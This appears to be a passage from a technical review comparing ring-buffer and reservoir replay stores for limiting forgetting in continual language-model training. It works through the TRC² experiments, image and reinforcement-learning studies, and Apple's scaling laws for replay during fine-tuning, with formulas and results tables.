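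The ring buffer holds examples from only the last two to eight steps, depending on whether the GPUs share it, so it has lost all of its C4 long before step 10,100. A larger ring buffer would only delay the loss. To keep any C4 until the end of training, a shared ring buffer would need more than 12.3 million slots, 750 times as many as the reservoir has.

### How often a chunk comes back

Suppose each batch brings b new chunks and the program draws d old chunks from the store. In a ring buffer a chunk lasts N/b batches, and in each of them the program draws it d/N times on average. The expected number of replays is therefore

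$$\frac{N}{b}\cdot\frac{d}{N}=\frac{d}{b}$$

A larger ring buffer replays a chunk later on average, but no more often. In TRC², each batch of 64 chunks comes with two draws from the ring buffer, so the buffer replays each chunk 1/32 times on average and never replays about 97% of chunks.

Averaged over all chunks, the reservoir gives exactly the same number, because it also makes two draws for every 64 new chunks. But it spreads them very unevenly. According to Vitter's analysis, the expected number of items that ever enter a reservoir is about

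$$N\left(1+\ln\frac{n}{N}\right)$$

which for a reservoir shared by all the GPUs in TRC² is 135,000 of the 22.5 million chunks, or 0.6%. Those few chunks get all the replays. If every micro-batch makes its own draw, each weight update takes 32 chunks from the reservoir, and any one slot comes up about once in 512 updates. A C4 chunk that is in the store when the C4 stage ends and survives to the end of training comes back about 23 times in the 12,000 steps in between. (With a separate reservoir on each GPU, there would be four times as many stored chunks, and each would come up a quarter as often.)

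Actual replay counts vary widely around those averages because slots are drawn at random with replacement. After 512 updates, about 37% of the slots will not have been drawn even once. *Experience Replay with Random Reshuffling* (2025) reduces this variation for ring buffers in reinforcement learning by shuffling the list of slot numbers, working through it, and reshuffling at the end, so that each slot is drawn exactly once per pass. A chunk that stays for three whole passes is therefore replayed three times. This would do nothing for the ring buffer in TRC², whose contents turn over after 32 batches while a pass would take 1,024. It could work well for the reservoir, where chunks stay for many passes.

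The uneven spread also bears on a common complaint about reservoirs. Brignac, Lobo and Mahalanobis (2023), in *Improving Replay Sample Selection and Storage for Less Forgetting in Continual Learning*, write that reservoir sampling tends in practice to favor samples from earlier tasks. Taken as a statement about what the store contains at a given moment, this contradicts the N/n result, at least for tasks of equal length and a correct implementation. But it is true of replay over the whole run. For a chunk i that arrives after the store is full, the expected number of replays by the time n chunks have gone by is about

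$$\frac{d}{b}\,\ln\frac{n}{i}$$

because the chunk has had a chance of being in the store ever since it arrived. By the end of the TRC² run, a chunk from step 1,000 has an expectation of about 0.1 replays and a chunk from step 21,000 about 0.0015. That may be no bad thing, since the model last trained on the early text the longest ago.

A model that trains repeatedly on a small sample may overfit, learning the stored chunks themselves and not the domain they came from. *Experience Replay for Continual Learning* (2018) reports a hint of this in reinforcement learning. On a stream of 900 million video-game-like frames, a reservoir of 50 million did about as well as a store of 450 million, but one of 5 million, roughly 1 frame in 200, led to slightly more forgetting. The paper suggests that the program may have overfitted to the few stored examples, though this is a guess. TRC² keeps a much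 smaller fraction of its stream, but overfitting probably depends on how many different chunks are stored and how often each one is repeated, and 16,384 chunks of varied text is still a lot of text.

A simple way to avoid the problem is to keep everything on disk, as Abbes and colleagues do. At four bytes per token, the entire TRC² stream would take about 11.5 gigabytes. A uniform draw from the full stream gives the same expected mixture of domains as a reservoir and hardly ever repeats a chunk. So a reservoir is mainly useful when the program isn't allowed to keep the text, the stream is too long, or reading from disk is too slow.

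### Where a reservoir falls short

A reservoir gives each domain slots in proportion to how long the model trained on it, regardless of how many it needs. A domain that lasted 20 of the 22,000 steps would have about 15 slots. Each domain's share also shrinks as the model trains on other text. If the TRC² run continued for 78,000 more steps on other text, C4 would fall from 45.5% of the reservoir to 10% and GSM8K from 9.1% to 2%.

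*Information-theoretic Online Memory Selection for Continual Learning* (2022) describes two variants of reservoir sampling. Weighted reservoir sampling gives each item a score and is more likely to keep items with higher scores. Class-balanced reservoir sampling aims to keep equal numbers of items from each class, and is the same as ordinary reservoir sampling when there is only one class. It could balance domains instead of classes if the program knows which domain each chunk belongs to.

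A small reservoir can miss a domain altogether. If a domain makes up a share s of all chunks so far, the chance that none of the N slots holds any of it is close to

$$(1-s)^{N}\approx e^{-sN}$$

as long as the stream is much longer than the store. With Chaudhry and colleagues' 85 slots for 85 image classes, s is 1/85 and the chance of missing a particular class is about 37%. On average about 31 of the 85 classes would be absent at the end. This fits with what Chaudhry and colleagues saw, which was that the reservoir often evicted some of the earlier classes entirely as more tasks arrived.

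A reservoir is less likely to miss a whole domain in language model training, because stores hold thousands of chunks and there are usually only a few domains. The chance that the TRC² reservoir ends up without GSM8K is practically zero. But a domain that filled only one of the 22,000 steps, about 131,000 tokens, would be missing 47% of the time. To keep the chance of a miss below 1%, the store needs about 4.6/s slots, where s is the domain's share of the stream. For a domain with 1% of the stream, that is 460 slots.

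A reservoir can also fill with duplicates, because it treats a chunk repeated on a later pass as new. GSM8K has about 7,500 training problems. If a problem and its solution average 200 tokens, the set has 1.5 million tokens, and the 2,000 steps go through it about 175 times. If the set is cut at the same places on every pass, it yields 11,700 different chunks. The 1,490 slots for GSM8K would then hold about 1,400 different chunks and 90 copies, which is harmless. But if the corpus had only 1,000 different chunks, the same slots would hold only about 775 of them, and nearly half the slots would hold copies.

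The program could offer each chunk to the store only on the first pass. This would remove the copies but run into the first problem, because GSM8K would then have about nine slots instead of 1,490. Brignac and colleagues point out that, even without exact copies, reservoir sampling doesn't account for whether a chunk is informative or much like those already stored.

### One ring buffer, or one for each task

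"Ring buffer" has two meanings in papers on replay. In reinforcement learning it normally means a single buffer for the whole stream. *Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay* describes the usual replay store as a circular buffer of this kind, in which the newest experience replaces the oldest. The recent store in TRC² works the same way.

Chaudhry and colleagues use the name "ring buffer" for a per-task design. It gives each class in each task a separate small buffer of equal size, and a new image can overwrite only an older image of its own class. Once a task ends, its stored images are never overwritten, so a good result for this design on images is not evidence that a stream-wide ring buffer protects an earlier domain.

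The guarantee requires the program to know which task each item belongs to, and to know the number of classes in advance so it can divide up the space. Slots for later tasks stay empty until those tasks arrive. Chaudhry and colleagues also warn that the examples from finished tasks never change, which could make overfitting worse. A reservoir adds no new examples of a finished domain either, and later chunks keep replacing the ones it has.

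With text, how well a ring buffer represents a domain also depends on the order of the corpus. Suppose 2,048 slots were divided evenly among the three domains in TRC², with a ring buffer for each. C4 would get 682 slots, less than one step's worth of text. Because the program cuts each sequence into eight neighboring chunks, those slots would hold text from only about 85 sequences, all from the very end of the C4 stage. If the corpus was well shuffled, these sequences would be as good as any other 85, although 682 chunks from 682 different sequences would be more varied. If it was ordered by date or topic, they could be quite unrepresentative.

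A reservoir for each domain samples the whole training stage, while a ring buffer keeps only the most recent chunks. *Memory Efficient Experience Replay for Streaming Learning* (2018) includes both a first-in-first-out queue for each class and a reservoir for each class in its comparisons. How to divide the slots and which chunk to overwrite are separate decisions, so equal space for each domain doesn't require a ring buffer.

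Chaudhry and colleagues also propose a hybrid that doesn't divide the memory in advance. It runs as an ordinary reservoir until some class has only one example left, then switches to a scheme that guarantees every class a minimum number of examples and makes room for new classes by removing examples from those with too many. The hybrid uses all the slots early on, when a per-task ring buffer leaves many empty, and still prevents a class from disappearing later.

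### What each half of a two-store design contributes

A few steps into each stage of TRC², the ring buffer supplies only text from the current domain, so all replay of earlier domains comes from the reservoir. At the end of training, with replay split evenly between the ring buffer and the reservoir by default, C4 and WikiText-103 each make up about 23% of the replayed chunks, and GSM8K, the current domain, makes up the other 55%. Replay is about 6% of all tokens, so replayed C4 text is a little over 1%.

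If the only aim were to remember earlier domains, it would be better to draw every replayed chunk from the reservoir, which would nearly double the amount of old text for the same computation. Khadangi's controller does shift the draw toward the reservoir when forgetting increases. The case for the ring buffer has to be that it helps the model learn the new domain by showing it some chunks twice. With 1/32 of a replay per chunk, that benefit can't be large. The ring buffer would be more useful on a stream that switches domain every few steps, because it would still hold chunks from the previous domain when the next one started.

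*Improvements of Dark Experience Replay and Reservoir Sampling* (Kobayashi, 2025) gives the ring buffer a larger role. The model learns new data from batches drawn from a first-in-first-out buffer and replays old data from a reservoir, with a coefficient setting the balance between the two. Kobayashi worries that a reservoir gradually stops taking in new data, which makes it a poor source for learning a new skill. In ordinary language-model training, the new batch already supplies the new data.

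The two designs also fill their reservoirs differently. Khadangi offers every chunk to both stores as it arrives, so a chunk can be in both at once. Kobayashi's reservoir receives an item only when the first-in-first-out buffer pushes it out, which prevents this overlap. At the sizes in TRC², the overlap is only one or two chunks by the end of training. With stores of a few dozen items and a short stream, it could take up a large part of the reservoir.

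## Which kind of store has done better in experiments?

Reservoirs have done best in most experiments, as long as the store holds at least a few examples of each thing the model has to remember. With smaller stores, a separate ring buffer for each class has done better. But most of the evidence comes from image classifiers, reinforcement learning and text classification, and many of the gaps are no bigger than the differences between repeated runs. The experiment closest to continual pretraining, on TRC², uses both kinds of store together and doesn't compare them.

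### Image classifiers

In 2019, Chaudhry and colleagues trained image classifiers on sequences of tasks, showing the model each image once, and tried several rules for filling the store. Two of their benchmarks, Split CIFAR and Split miniImageNet, each divide 100 kinds of object into 20 tasks of five. Three tasks served to choose the settings, which left 17 tasks and 85 classes for the results. The table gives the average accuracy on all 17 tasks at the end of training, in percent, over five runs:

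| Stored images per class | CIFAR, ring buffers | CIFAR, reservoir | miniImageNet, ring buffers | miniImageNet, reservoir |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56.2 | 53.1 | 49.0 | 44.4 |
| 3 | 60.9 | 59.7 | 53.5 | 50.7 |
| 5 | 62.6 | 65.5 | 54.2 | 56.2 |
| 13 | 64.3 | 68.5 | 55.9 | 61.3 |

Without replay, the model reached 40.6% on CIFAR and 34.7% on miniImageNet, so using either kind of store mattered much more than which kind it was. Training on all the tasks together gave 68.3% and 62.4%, which the largest reservoirs roughly matched. Chaudhry and colleagues conclude that a reservoir works best unless the store holds fewer than three images per class. On these two benchmarks the ring buffers were still slightly ahead at three, but the standard deviations are mostly between one and four points, so the exact size at which the reservoir overtakes them is uncertain. On their other two benchmarks,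 handwritten digits with scrambled pixels and photographs of birds, the ring buffers also did better with one image per class. With larger stores the reservoir was level or ahead by at most two points.

A reservoir with only as many slots as there are classes loses some classes entirely, which explains the top row. Two other rules keep every class by choosing images near the class average or near cluster centers, and both came within half a point of the ring buffers on CIFAR. So in a tiny store, keeping every class mattered much more than which image represented each one.

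The reservoir's lead in larger stores seems to come from the model learning the tasks better to begin with, rather than forgetting less. With 13 images per class on CIFAR, accuracy fell from its peak by an average of 5 points with the reservoir and 6 with the ring buffers, yet the reservoir's final accuracy was 4.2 points higher. A likely reason is that the ring buffers reserve slots for classes that haven't arrived yet. They would fill only 65 of the 1,105 slots during the first task, while the reservoir would fill them all. At the start of the second task, the model with the reservoir could replay 17 times as many different images.

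Chaudhry and colleagues propose a hybrid store that starts as a reservoir and later guarantees each class a minimum number of slots, which is meant to combine the benefits of reservoirs and ring buffers. They tested it on CIFAR with 85 slots, an average of one per class by the end. Over three runs, it matched the reservoir's higher accuracy during the early tasks. Once the store became crowded, it did better than the reservoir and at least as well as the ring buffers. It also did at least as well as ring buffers that use the whole store from the start and shrink as new classes arrive.

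The threshold of a few examples per class doesn't carry over to text. Thirteen photographs can give a fair idea of what a bicycle looks like, but thirteen chunks of 128 tokens are far too few to represent Wikipedia. The risk of leaving a domain out altogether does carry over, but with a reservoir of thousands of slots, only very short domains are at risk.

### Reinforcement learning

A year earlier, *Selective Experience Replay for Lifelong Learning* (Isele and Cosgun, 2018) compared stores for a program that learned to drive a simulated car through five kinds of road junction, one after another, with 10,000 experiences of each. The program forgot earlier junctions when it used a first-in-first-out buffer of 1,000 experiences, which is a ring buffer for the whole stream. With an unlimited buffer, it resisted forgetting and even did better than programs trained on a single junction for the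 same number of steps.

They then added a limited long-term store to a small first-in-first-out buffer, and tried four rules for what the long-term store should keep:

- experiences with large prediction errors ("surprise")
- experiences with large rewards
- a uniform random sample, which they call distribution matching and which is equivalent to a reservoir
- experiences unlike the others in the store, to cover as many situations as possible

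The surprise and reward rules failed to prevent forgetting. The reservoir and the coverage rule both performed almost as well as the unlimited buffer, with the reservoir slightly ahead. The reservoir also did best when the program had to navigate a grid of rooms and when a network learned handwritten digits two at a time. Isele and Cosgun argue that the surprise rule failed because the program makes large errors on what it has not learned, so a store full of those experiences is a poor record of what it has learned.

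The reservoir did worse in one test, in which the program trained on right turns for 2,000 steps and then on a six-lane crossing for 25,000. It remembered right turns better with the coverage rule. A reservoir gives each domain slots in proportion to its share of the training, so short domains get few. Right turns would have only about 7% of the slots by the end. The coverage rule avoids this problem by keeping more of whatever is rare.

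These experiments also support keeping a small first-in-first-out buffer of recent data next to the reservoir. When Isele and Cosgun removed that buffer and trained from the long-term store alone, the program did acceptably but worse than with both. *ARROW* (2026) still uses both, storing 262,144 observations in each and drawing on both in every training batch. But the recent buffer is much less useful for a language model with replay, because the model already trains on every new batch.

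Kobayashi tries to get some of the same benefit inside the reservoir itself, by making it accept more new data. The usual acceptance probability, N/n for a store of N slots, shrinks as items arrive, so Kobayashi replaces the item count n with a counter that grows more slowly. In one version, the probability becomes about

$$\frac{1}{1+\ln(n/N)}$$

In a test with a simulated robot arm that had to reach randomly placed targets, the ordinary reservoir of 512 items was accepting only 0.1% of new experiences by the end of training, while the modified one was accepting 12.7%. In the hardest version of the task, the modified reservoir improved the score from −16.1 to −8.1, where zero is best. Each score is an average over 20 trials that gives more weight to the worst ones. Splitting the reservoir into two, with the first passing its discards to the second, left the score almost unchanged at −8.2.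 Also leaving out data that the method judged to be wrong improved it to −7.6.

The same change would make a reservoir useless for protecting earlier domains. If TRC² used this formula for its 16,384 slots, the store would accept about 12% of new chunks by the GSM8K stage. The number of older chunks would halve roughly every 90 steps, and after 2,000 steps of GSM8K the store would almost certainly hold no web text or Wikipedia. Newer data helps the robot arm because its older experiences come from a time when it moved badly, but old web text doesn't get worse with age.

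### Tasks with text

For language, Araujo, Balabin and colleagues (2022), in *How Relevant is Selective Memory Population in Lifelong Language Learning?*, compared seven ways of filling the store. They adapted BERT, an older language model, to classify text and to find answers in passages, and trained it on several datasets in a row. The classification data had 575,000 training examples from five datasets. The store held 10% of the total, and they replayed one old example for every hundred new ones. They ran each sequence in four orders, five times each.

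| Rule for filling the store | Classification accuracy (%) | Question answering (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Reservoir | 71.0 | 58.0 |
| Fixed random percentage of each task | 70.3 | 57.8 |
| Smallest margin between the top answers | 69.7 | 57.7 |
| Ring buffer for each class or task | 69.5 | 58.4 |
| Highest loss | 63.7 | 56.0 |
| Closest to the class average | 61.6 | 56.6 |
| Surprise | 60.9 | 58.0 |

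F1 measures how many words the model's answer shares with the correct one. The reservoir came first on classification, and the ring buffers came first on question answering, where the questions had no classes and each task got one buffer. Neither lead is secure. The reservoir led in only two of the four classification orders, and in one of the others its accuracy had a standard deviation of six points across runs. In question answering, the ring buffers led the reservoir by 0.4 points, and most of that gap comes from a single order.

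With these settings, the choice of store could make little difference. At one replayed example per hundred, the program would draw about 5,750 examples during the classification run from a store that could hold 57,500, so it would replay at most 10% of the slots. This may also be why most rules did no better with a larger store. With a store of 50% to 70% of the data, all seven rules did about equally well.

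It is clearer that some rules did badly. Choosing by loss or by surprise filled the store with examples from the latest tasks, and forgetting was generally worst for the tasks with the fewest stored examples. Training with the rule based on class averages also took 2 hours 16 minutes, against 49 minutes with the reservoir, because that rule has to keep updating the averages.

Selecting examples by difficulty has done better in later experiments on language models. *SuRe* (2025) trains a model on a sequence of language tasks and fills a store of only 300 examples with those the model predicts worst. When stores were updated after each task, this beat a random choice by 0.9 points with one replayed example for every two new ones (74.2% against 73.4%), and by 1.7 points with one for every 16. The timing of the updates mattered as much as the rule for choosing examples. Updating a random store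 after each task instead of during training raised the score by 2.4 points with one replayed example for every two new ones, but lowered it by 1.2 points with one for every eight. The three papers also measure surprise differently. Isele and Cosgun use the error in predicted reward, while Araujo and colleagues use the change in the model's uncertainty from one batch to the next, so the papers' results on surprise don't directly contradict each other.

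In *SPRInG* (2026), which adapts a language model to individual users as their writing changes, the best rule for choosing what to store was to keep the examples with the highest scores for difficulty and change. On writing abstracts, this rule scored 0.351 on ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with the user's real text, against about 0.333 for two rules that spread the store across topics. The rules hardly differed on writing reviews. The test covered only 20 users per task.

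In one experiment with language models, by Osborne and colleagues, keeping recent text worked better than keeping a reservoir. The models predicted each word of the next day's tweets from the previous two words. When each model was built from five days' worth of text, perplexity on day 25 (lower is better) was 622 for a window of the latest tweets, 632 for a reservoir and 602 for a sample biased towards recent tweets. A model built from all the tweets so far got 598. The window is in effect a ring buffer, so a ring buffer beat a reservoir here, but there was no earlier domain to forget, and the models learned only from the stored text.

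### What the TRC² results show

Khadangi trained the models from scratch on C4, then on WikiText-103 from step 10,000 and GSM8K from step 20,000. The five versions of TRC² have 149 to 560 million parameters. Khadangi compared them with 21 other models of 144 to 545 million parameters from seven families: an ordinary transformer, Mamba (which replaces attention with a running state), two designs that send each token to a few specialized subnetworks, one that connects layers differently, and two continual learning methods called FALCON and LoraDRS. The main results are averages over three random seeds.

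Khadangi examines the 226-million-parameter version most closely. Just after each stage, its perplexity was 38 on C4, 21.7 on WikiText-103 and 31.3 on GSM8K. Khadangi then removed parts of it and trained again. The "thalamic" module passes signals between layers. The "hippocampal" module contains the retrieval memory and both replay stores. At the end of training, the four variants had these perplexities and forgetting scores:

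| Variant | C4 | WikiText-103 | GSM8K | Forgetting score, step 20,000 | Forgetting score, step 22,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 990 | 68.7 | 31.3 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| No thalamic module | 1,285 | 55.3 | 30.9 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| No hippocampal module | 2,016 | 613 | 27.4 | 1.19 | 0.76 |
| Neither | 2,050 | 550 | 26.8 | 1.23 | 0.78 |

Even the full model forgot most of what it had learned about web text. Its perplexity on C4 rose from 38 to 990, a rise in loss of 3.3, which would make it useless for writing ordinary web prose. Removing the hippocampal module raised the final loss by another 0.7 on C4 and by 2.2 on WikiText-103. It also lowered the loss on GSM8K by about 0.13, so protecting the older domains made the model slightly worse on the newest one.

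The reservoir holds about equal numbers of C4 and WikiText-103 chunks at the end, so the amount of replay doesn't explain why the module protected WikiText-103 so much better than C4. C4 is much more varied, which could explain some of the difference, since 7,450 chunks are a thinner sample of the web than of Wikipedia. The model had also trained on other text for 12,000 steps since C4 but only 2,000 since WikiText-103.

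### How the forgetting score works

Final perplexity can mislead if a model happens to be doing unusually well or badly on the last step. Khadangi therefore also averages forgetting over time. For each earlier domain, the forgetting at step s is the rise in loss since the end of that domain's own stage, or zero if the loss has fallen:

$$F(s) = \max\bigl(0,\ \ln \mathrm{PPL}(s) - \ln \mathrm{PPL}_{\text{after stage}}\bigr)$$

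The score at step t is the average of F over all the steps since tracking began at t₀:

$$\mathrm{AUFC}(t) = \frac{1}{t-t_0}\int_{t_0}^{t} F(s)\,ds$$

If the loss on C4 were 0.2 above its reference for half of that time and 1.0 above it for the other half, the score would be 0.6. Khadangi then averages the scores of the earlier domains. The name stands for "area under the forgetting curve", although the score is really the curve's average height, because the area is divided by the length of time.

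For the full model, the value of 0.63 at step 20,000 means that the loss on C4 was on average 0.63 higher during the WikiText-103 stage than at the end of the C4 stage. This corresponds to a perplexity about 1.9 times as high. For the variant without the module, the value of 1.19 corresponds to a perplexity about 3.3 times as high.

The scores then drop to 0.44 and 0.76 by step 22,000, even though perplexity on C4 got far worse over the last 2,000 steps. This is probably because WikiText-103 joins the average at that point. If tracking began at step 10,000 for both domains, WikiText-103 would add 10,000 steps of zero forgetting to the average, which fits the reported numbers. So 0.44 against 0.76 is a fair comparison between two variants at the same step, but the fall from 0.63 to 0.44 doesn't mean the model recovered anything.

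### What TRC² can't show

Removing the hippocampal module also removes the retrieval memory, the ring buffer and the reservoir, so the gap between 0.44 and 0.76 could come from any of them. Without the module, the model processed about 147,000 tokens per second instead of 103,000, a gain of 43%. Replay by itself adds only about 6% to the tokens, so most of the slowdown must come from the rest of the module, although how much a part slows training is weak evidence of how much it helps.

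The appendices don't settle the question. They break down each module's parameters and memory, plot the training curves, and repeat the whole experiment with the three domains in the five other possible orders. TRC² forgot less than the other models in all five, but none of these runs has replay without retrieval, retrieval without replay, or one store without the other. Setting the weight of the replay loss to zero and changing nothing else would have been enough to separate the effects of replay and retrieval.

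The other models don't help to isolate the effect of replay either, because Khadangi doesn't describe any of them as using it. LoraDRS comes from a line of work on learning without stored examples. Khadangi therefore compares a new architecture that has replay and retrieval with various architectures that have neither. An ordinary transformer with the same two stores would have been a more informative baseline.

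Replay can't explain the largest gap in the paper, which is on the math problems of GSM8K. TRC² ended with perplexities of 30 to 56, against about 1,200 to 92,000 for the other models, but the variants of TRC² without the hippocampal module did even better, at about 27. An ordinary transformer with a perplexity of 1,700 still predicted about 51% of the tokens correctly, which suggests that it was extremely overconfident about the ones it got wrong. Such overconfidence is a typical sign of overfitting, and 2,000 steps go through the small GSM8K training set around 175 times. Something else in TRC², or in how the models were trained, must have kept TRC² from overfitting.

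The scores at step 20,000, before training on GSM8K begins, are more useful. TRC² without the hippocampal module scored 1.19, within the other models' range of 1.11 to 1.25, so the module accounts for nearly all of the advantage in remembering C4 during the WikiText-103 stage. This is decent evidence that stored text or stored vectors helped, but it doesn't show whether a developer should use a ring buffer or a reservoir.

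### When all the earlier text fits on disk

For most developers, the choice between the two kinds of store matters less than these experiments suggest, because they can keep all the earlier text on disk and sample it uniformly, as if from a very large reservoir. If the resulting mixture contains too little of a short domain, they can change the sampling proportions at any time, whereas with a bounded store they couldn't recover chunks already discarded.

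Keeping everything also makes it easy to replay fresh text each time, which can protect the model better than repeating the same passages. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) trained a language model on new facts while replaying passages from WikiText. When one fixed set of passages was reused for 24 epochs (passes through the training data), the model memorized the set, and perplexity on unseen WikiText rose from 24.6 to 172. When new passages were drawn for each epoch, perplexity ended at 10.8, slightly better than the starting model's 11.7. However, every method tested left the model worse than it had been at the start on LAMBADA, a test made of passages from novels.

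A model can memorize its stored examples and still benefit from replaying them. Chaudhry and colleagues trained a classifier on rotated digits with ten stored images from the first task. The loss on those ten fell almost to zero, but the model still did better on unseen images from the first task than it did without replay. Training on the ten images alone cut accuracy on that task from 85% to 40%, so the new task's data kept the model from overfitting so badly. The risk of overfitting grows as the stored examples are repeated more often, which is one more reason to prefer a large store to a small one.

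Some developers do need to limit what they store. *LLM Evolution as an Industry-Scale Ecosystem* (2026), a survey of continual learning for language models, identifies storage and privacy as the main constraints on replay. A service that learns from its users' messages may have permission to process them but not to keep them all. Data protection laws such as the EU's also give people the right to have their personal data erased in many circumstances.

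A ring buffer deletes old text automatically, so a developer who is allowed to keep messages for only 30 days can choose a size that never holds anything older. A reservoir might keep a message from the first day for years. To honor a deletion request, the developer has to record where each chunk came from and remove the right ones. What remains is still a uniform sample of the text that nobody asked to delete, but filling the empty slots with whatever arrives next would bias the sample towards recent text. With either store, deleting a chunk doesn't undo what the model has already learned from it.

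Storage space is a weaker reason to limit the store, even on small devices, because one gigabyte holds about 250 million tokens. A phone with room for a language model usually has room for a large reservoir too. If the stream never ends or storage is too slow, a reservoir is the safer default for remembering earlier domains, with a guaranteed minimum for each domain if some are short and the program can tell them apart.

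## How much replay does fine-tuning on a small corpus need?

A replay share of about 1% removes at least half of the forgetting that replay can remove, and for a model with a billion parameters it leaves very little forgetting. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (Bethune, Grangier and colleagues, 2025) reports this result from a large experiment at Apple, which measured forgetting as the loss on pretraining text at the point where the model does best on the new corpus. Papers on fine-tuning through a series of tasks quote even smaller percentages, but those usually describe the size of the replay store, and the actual replay share can be many times higher.

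### The Apple experiment

Bethune and colleagues pretrained five models, with 41 million, 109 million, 334 million, 665 million and 1.27 billion parameters, on a large web corpus. They then fine-tuned each on 12 domains from the Pile, a public collection of text from many sources, including arXiv papers, Wikipedia, emails from the energy company Enron, and mathematics problems from DeepMind. To imitate a developer with little data, they cut each domain to five sizes between 300,000 and 30 million tokens. They tried replay shares of 0, 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 5%, for a total of 1,500 runs. They drew the replayed text fresh from the pretraining corpus, without repeats.

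A model fine-tuned on a small corpus soon starts to memorize it. Its loss on held-out text from the new domain falls to a minimum and then rises, while its loss on pretraining text rises throughout. Bethune and colleagues measure both losses at the point where the held-out loss is lowest.

For each domain they fitted one formula to the loss on pretraining text after fine-tuning:

$$L_{\text{pt}} = L^0_{\text{pt}} + A\,\frac{D^{\beta}}{\bigl((1+Bp)\,N\bigr)^{\alpha}} + E$$

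Here p is the replay share, which earlier sections called α, and α is now an exponent. L⁰ is the loss on pretraining text before fine-tuning, so the terms after it measure forgetting. D is the number of different tokens in the new corpus, N is the number of parameters, and A, B, E, α and β are positive constants that differ by domain.

The middle term matters most. It grows with D because a larger corpus takes longer to overfit, so the model trains for more steps before it reaches its best point and drifts further from where it started. The amount of growth depends on the domain. Going from 300,000 tokens to 30 million multiplies the term by 1.6 for Wikipedia, where β is 0.10, and by 7.6 for DeepMind mathematics, where β is 0.44. The term shrinks with N because larger models forget less.

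In this formula, replay appears only in the factor 1 + Bp, which multiplies the number of parameters, so it reduces forgetting exactly as much as making the model that many times bigger would. For arXiv, B is 544, and a 1% share gives 1 + 5.44 = 6.44. A model with 41 million parameters and 1% replay should therefore forget as much as a model with 264 million parameters and no replay. Bethune and colleagues interpret this as a division of the network, in which a fraction p of the parameters is devoted to the old text and is B times as effective there because the features already suit it. They don't measure any such division inside the models.

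The last term, E, is 0.05 or 0.06 in every domain, and replay doesn't reduce it. Pretraining ended with a very low learning rate, which helps a model settle into a good minimum, and fine-tuning used about three times that rate. Bethune and colleagues argue that this increase would undo some of the benefit even if all the training text were old. A 0.05 rise in loss raises perplexity by about 5%. Lowering the learning rate again at the end might reverse part of this rise, but they kept the rate constant because a declining schedule requires knowing in advance when the model will reach its best point.

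### Is 1% enough?

A replay share p divides the middle term by (1 + Bp)^α. These are the divisors that follow from the fitted constants for four of the domains:

| New domain | α | B | 0.1% replay | 1% replay | 5% replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.53 | 287 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 4.3 |
| Enron emails | 0.46 | 1,560 | 1.5 | 3.6 | 7.5 |
| arXiv | 0.74 | 544 | 1.4 | 4.0 | 12 |
| DeepMind mathematics | 0.74 | 9,135 | 5.6 | 28 | 93 |

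For the other eight domains, 1% replay reduces the term by a factor of 2.4 (web pages linked from Reddit) to 9 (European Parliament proceedings). Replay helps most with DeepMind mathematics, which is very unlike web text and causes the most forgetting. Wikipedia resembles the pretraining text, so there is less forgetting to prevent.

Whether the remaining forgetting is small enough depends mostly on the model's size. The next table gives the total rise in loss on pretraining text, including E, that the formula predicts after fine-tuning on 30 million tokens. The published exponents have only two decimals, so the figures could be off by 10% or 20%.

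| New domain | 41M parameters, no replay | 41M, 1% replay | 1.27B parameters, no replay | 1.27B, 1% replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Enron emails | 0.47 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| arXiv | 0.68 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| DeepMind mathematics | 1.82 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.06 |

For the largest model, 1% replay is enough. Nearly all of the remaining rise is E, so more replay would barely help. With the same share, the smallest model's perplexity on pretraining text is still 24% higher after training on arXiv. A 5% share would roughly halve the rise in loss, from 0.22 to 0.11. The paper's abstract says that 1% "prevents the model from forgetting the pretraining set", which is fair for the large models but too strong for the small ones.

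The formula's average error is 0.49% of the whole loss, most of which was there before fine-tuning. If the loss is 3, that error is about 0.015, which is a quarter of the increase when forgetting raises the loss by 0.06. For large models, the formula therefore can't reliably distinguish small differences in forgetting. Another version, in which forgetting disappears as the replay share approaches 100%, had an error of 0.67%, so the data only mildly favor the idea that replay acts like extra parameters. No run used more than 5% replay, so the formula is a poor guide to larger shares.

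The fitted formula extrapolates well to bigger models and corpora. Bethune and colleagues refitted it using only models of up to 334 million parameters and corpora of up to 3 million tokens, then predicted the results for the two larger models on 9 and 30 million tokens. The average error on pretraining loss was 0.83%. Fitting the formula on small runs could save a developer a lot of computing time, because the 334-million-parameter model reached its best point on 3 million tokens in under half an hour on four GPUs, while the largest model needed up to seven hours on eight.

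### Stopping at the best point

Bethune and colleagues took their results at the step where loss on the new domain was lowest, which limits how long the model has to forget. Every run lasted 12,000 steps, but in the example they plot, the model with 1% replay reached its minimum after about 1,800. Pretraining loss keeps rising after that, so a developer who trains for longer should expect more forgetting than the formula predicts. Developers often train past the minimum, for instance because a score on some task is still improving, or because they have no held-out text and train for a fixed number of epochs.

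Replaying a 1% share also takes very little old text. Over 1,800 steps of 32 sequences of 1,024 tokens, it comes to about 600,000 tokens, which would take up a couple of megabytes. To test whether even less would be enough, Bethune and colleagues fine-tuned the smallest model on arXiv with 1% replay but limited the supply of old text to between 32,000 and 3.2 million tokens. With a small arXiv corpus, training was short and a very small supply worked as well as a large one. With a large corpus, a model given a small supply saw the same old passages many times, overfitted to them and forgot more. Over 1,800 steps, it would see a supply of 32,000 tokens about 18 times.

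The best stopping point comes later as the replay share rises, so a larger share takes a little more compute than the extra tokens alone would require. The minimum loss on the new domain hardly changed between 0 and 5% replay. In some runs replay lowered it slightly, because the old text reduced memorization.

Much larger shares can make sense for that second reason. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, Kotha and Liang (2026) trained models with 150 million parameters on web text and then on only 4 million tokens of mathematics, code or instructions, with replay shares from 25% to 87.5%. To match the loss on the new domain that they got with the best share, ordinary fine-tuning would have needed 1.09 times as much new text for code and up to 1.87 times as much for the other domains. Replay at these shares also cut forgetting substantially, but Kotha and Liang chose the shares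 to improve learning, so their results give a developer who only wants to prevent forgetting no reason to go that high. Replay doesn't fully make up for a domain being new to the model. In *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026), a model that had seen some of a music corpus during pretraining ended with a lower loss on that corpus than one that hadn't, at every replay setting tested.

### Fine-tuning on one task after another

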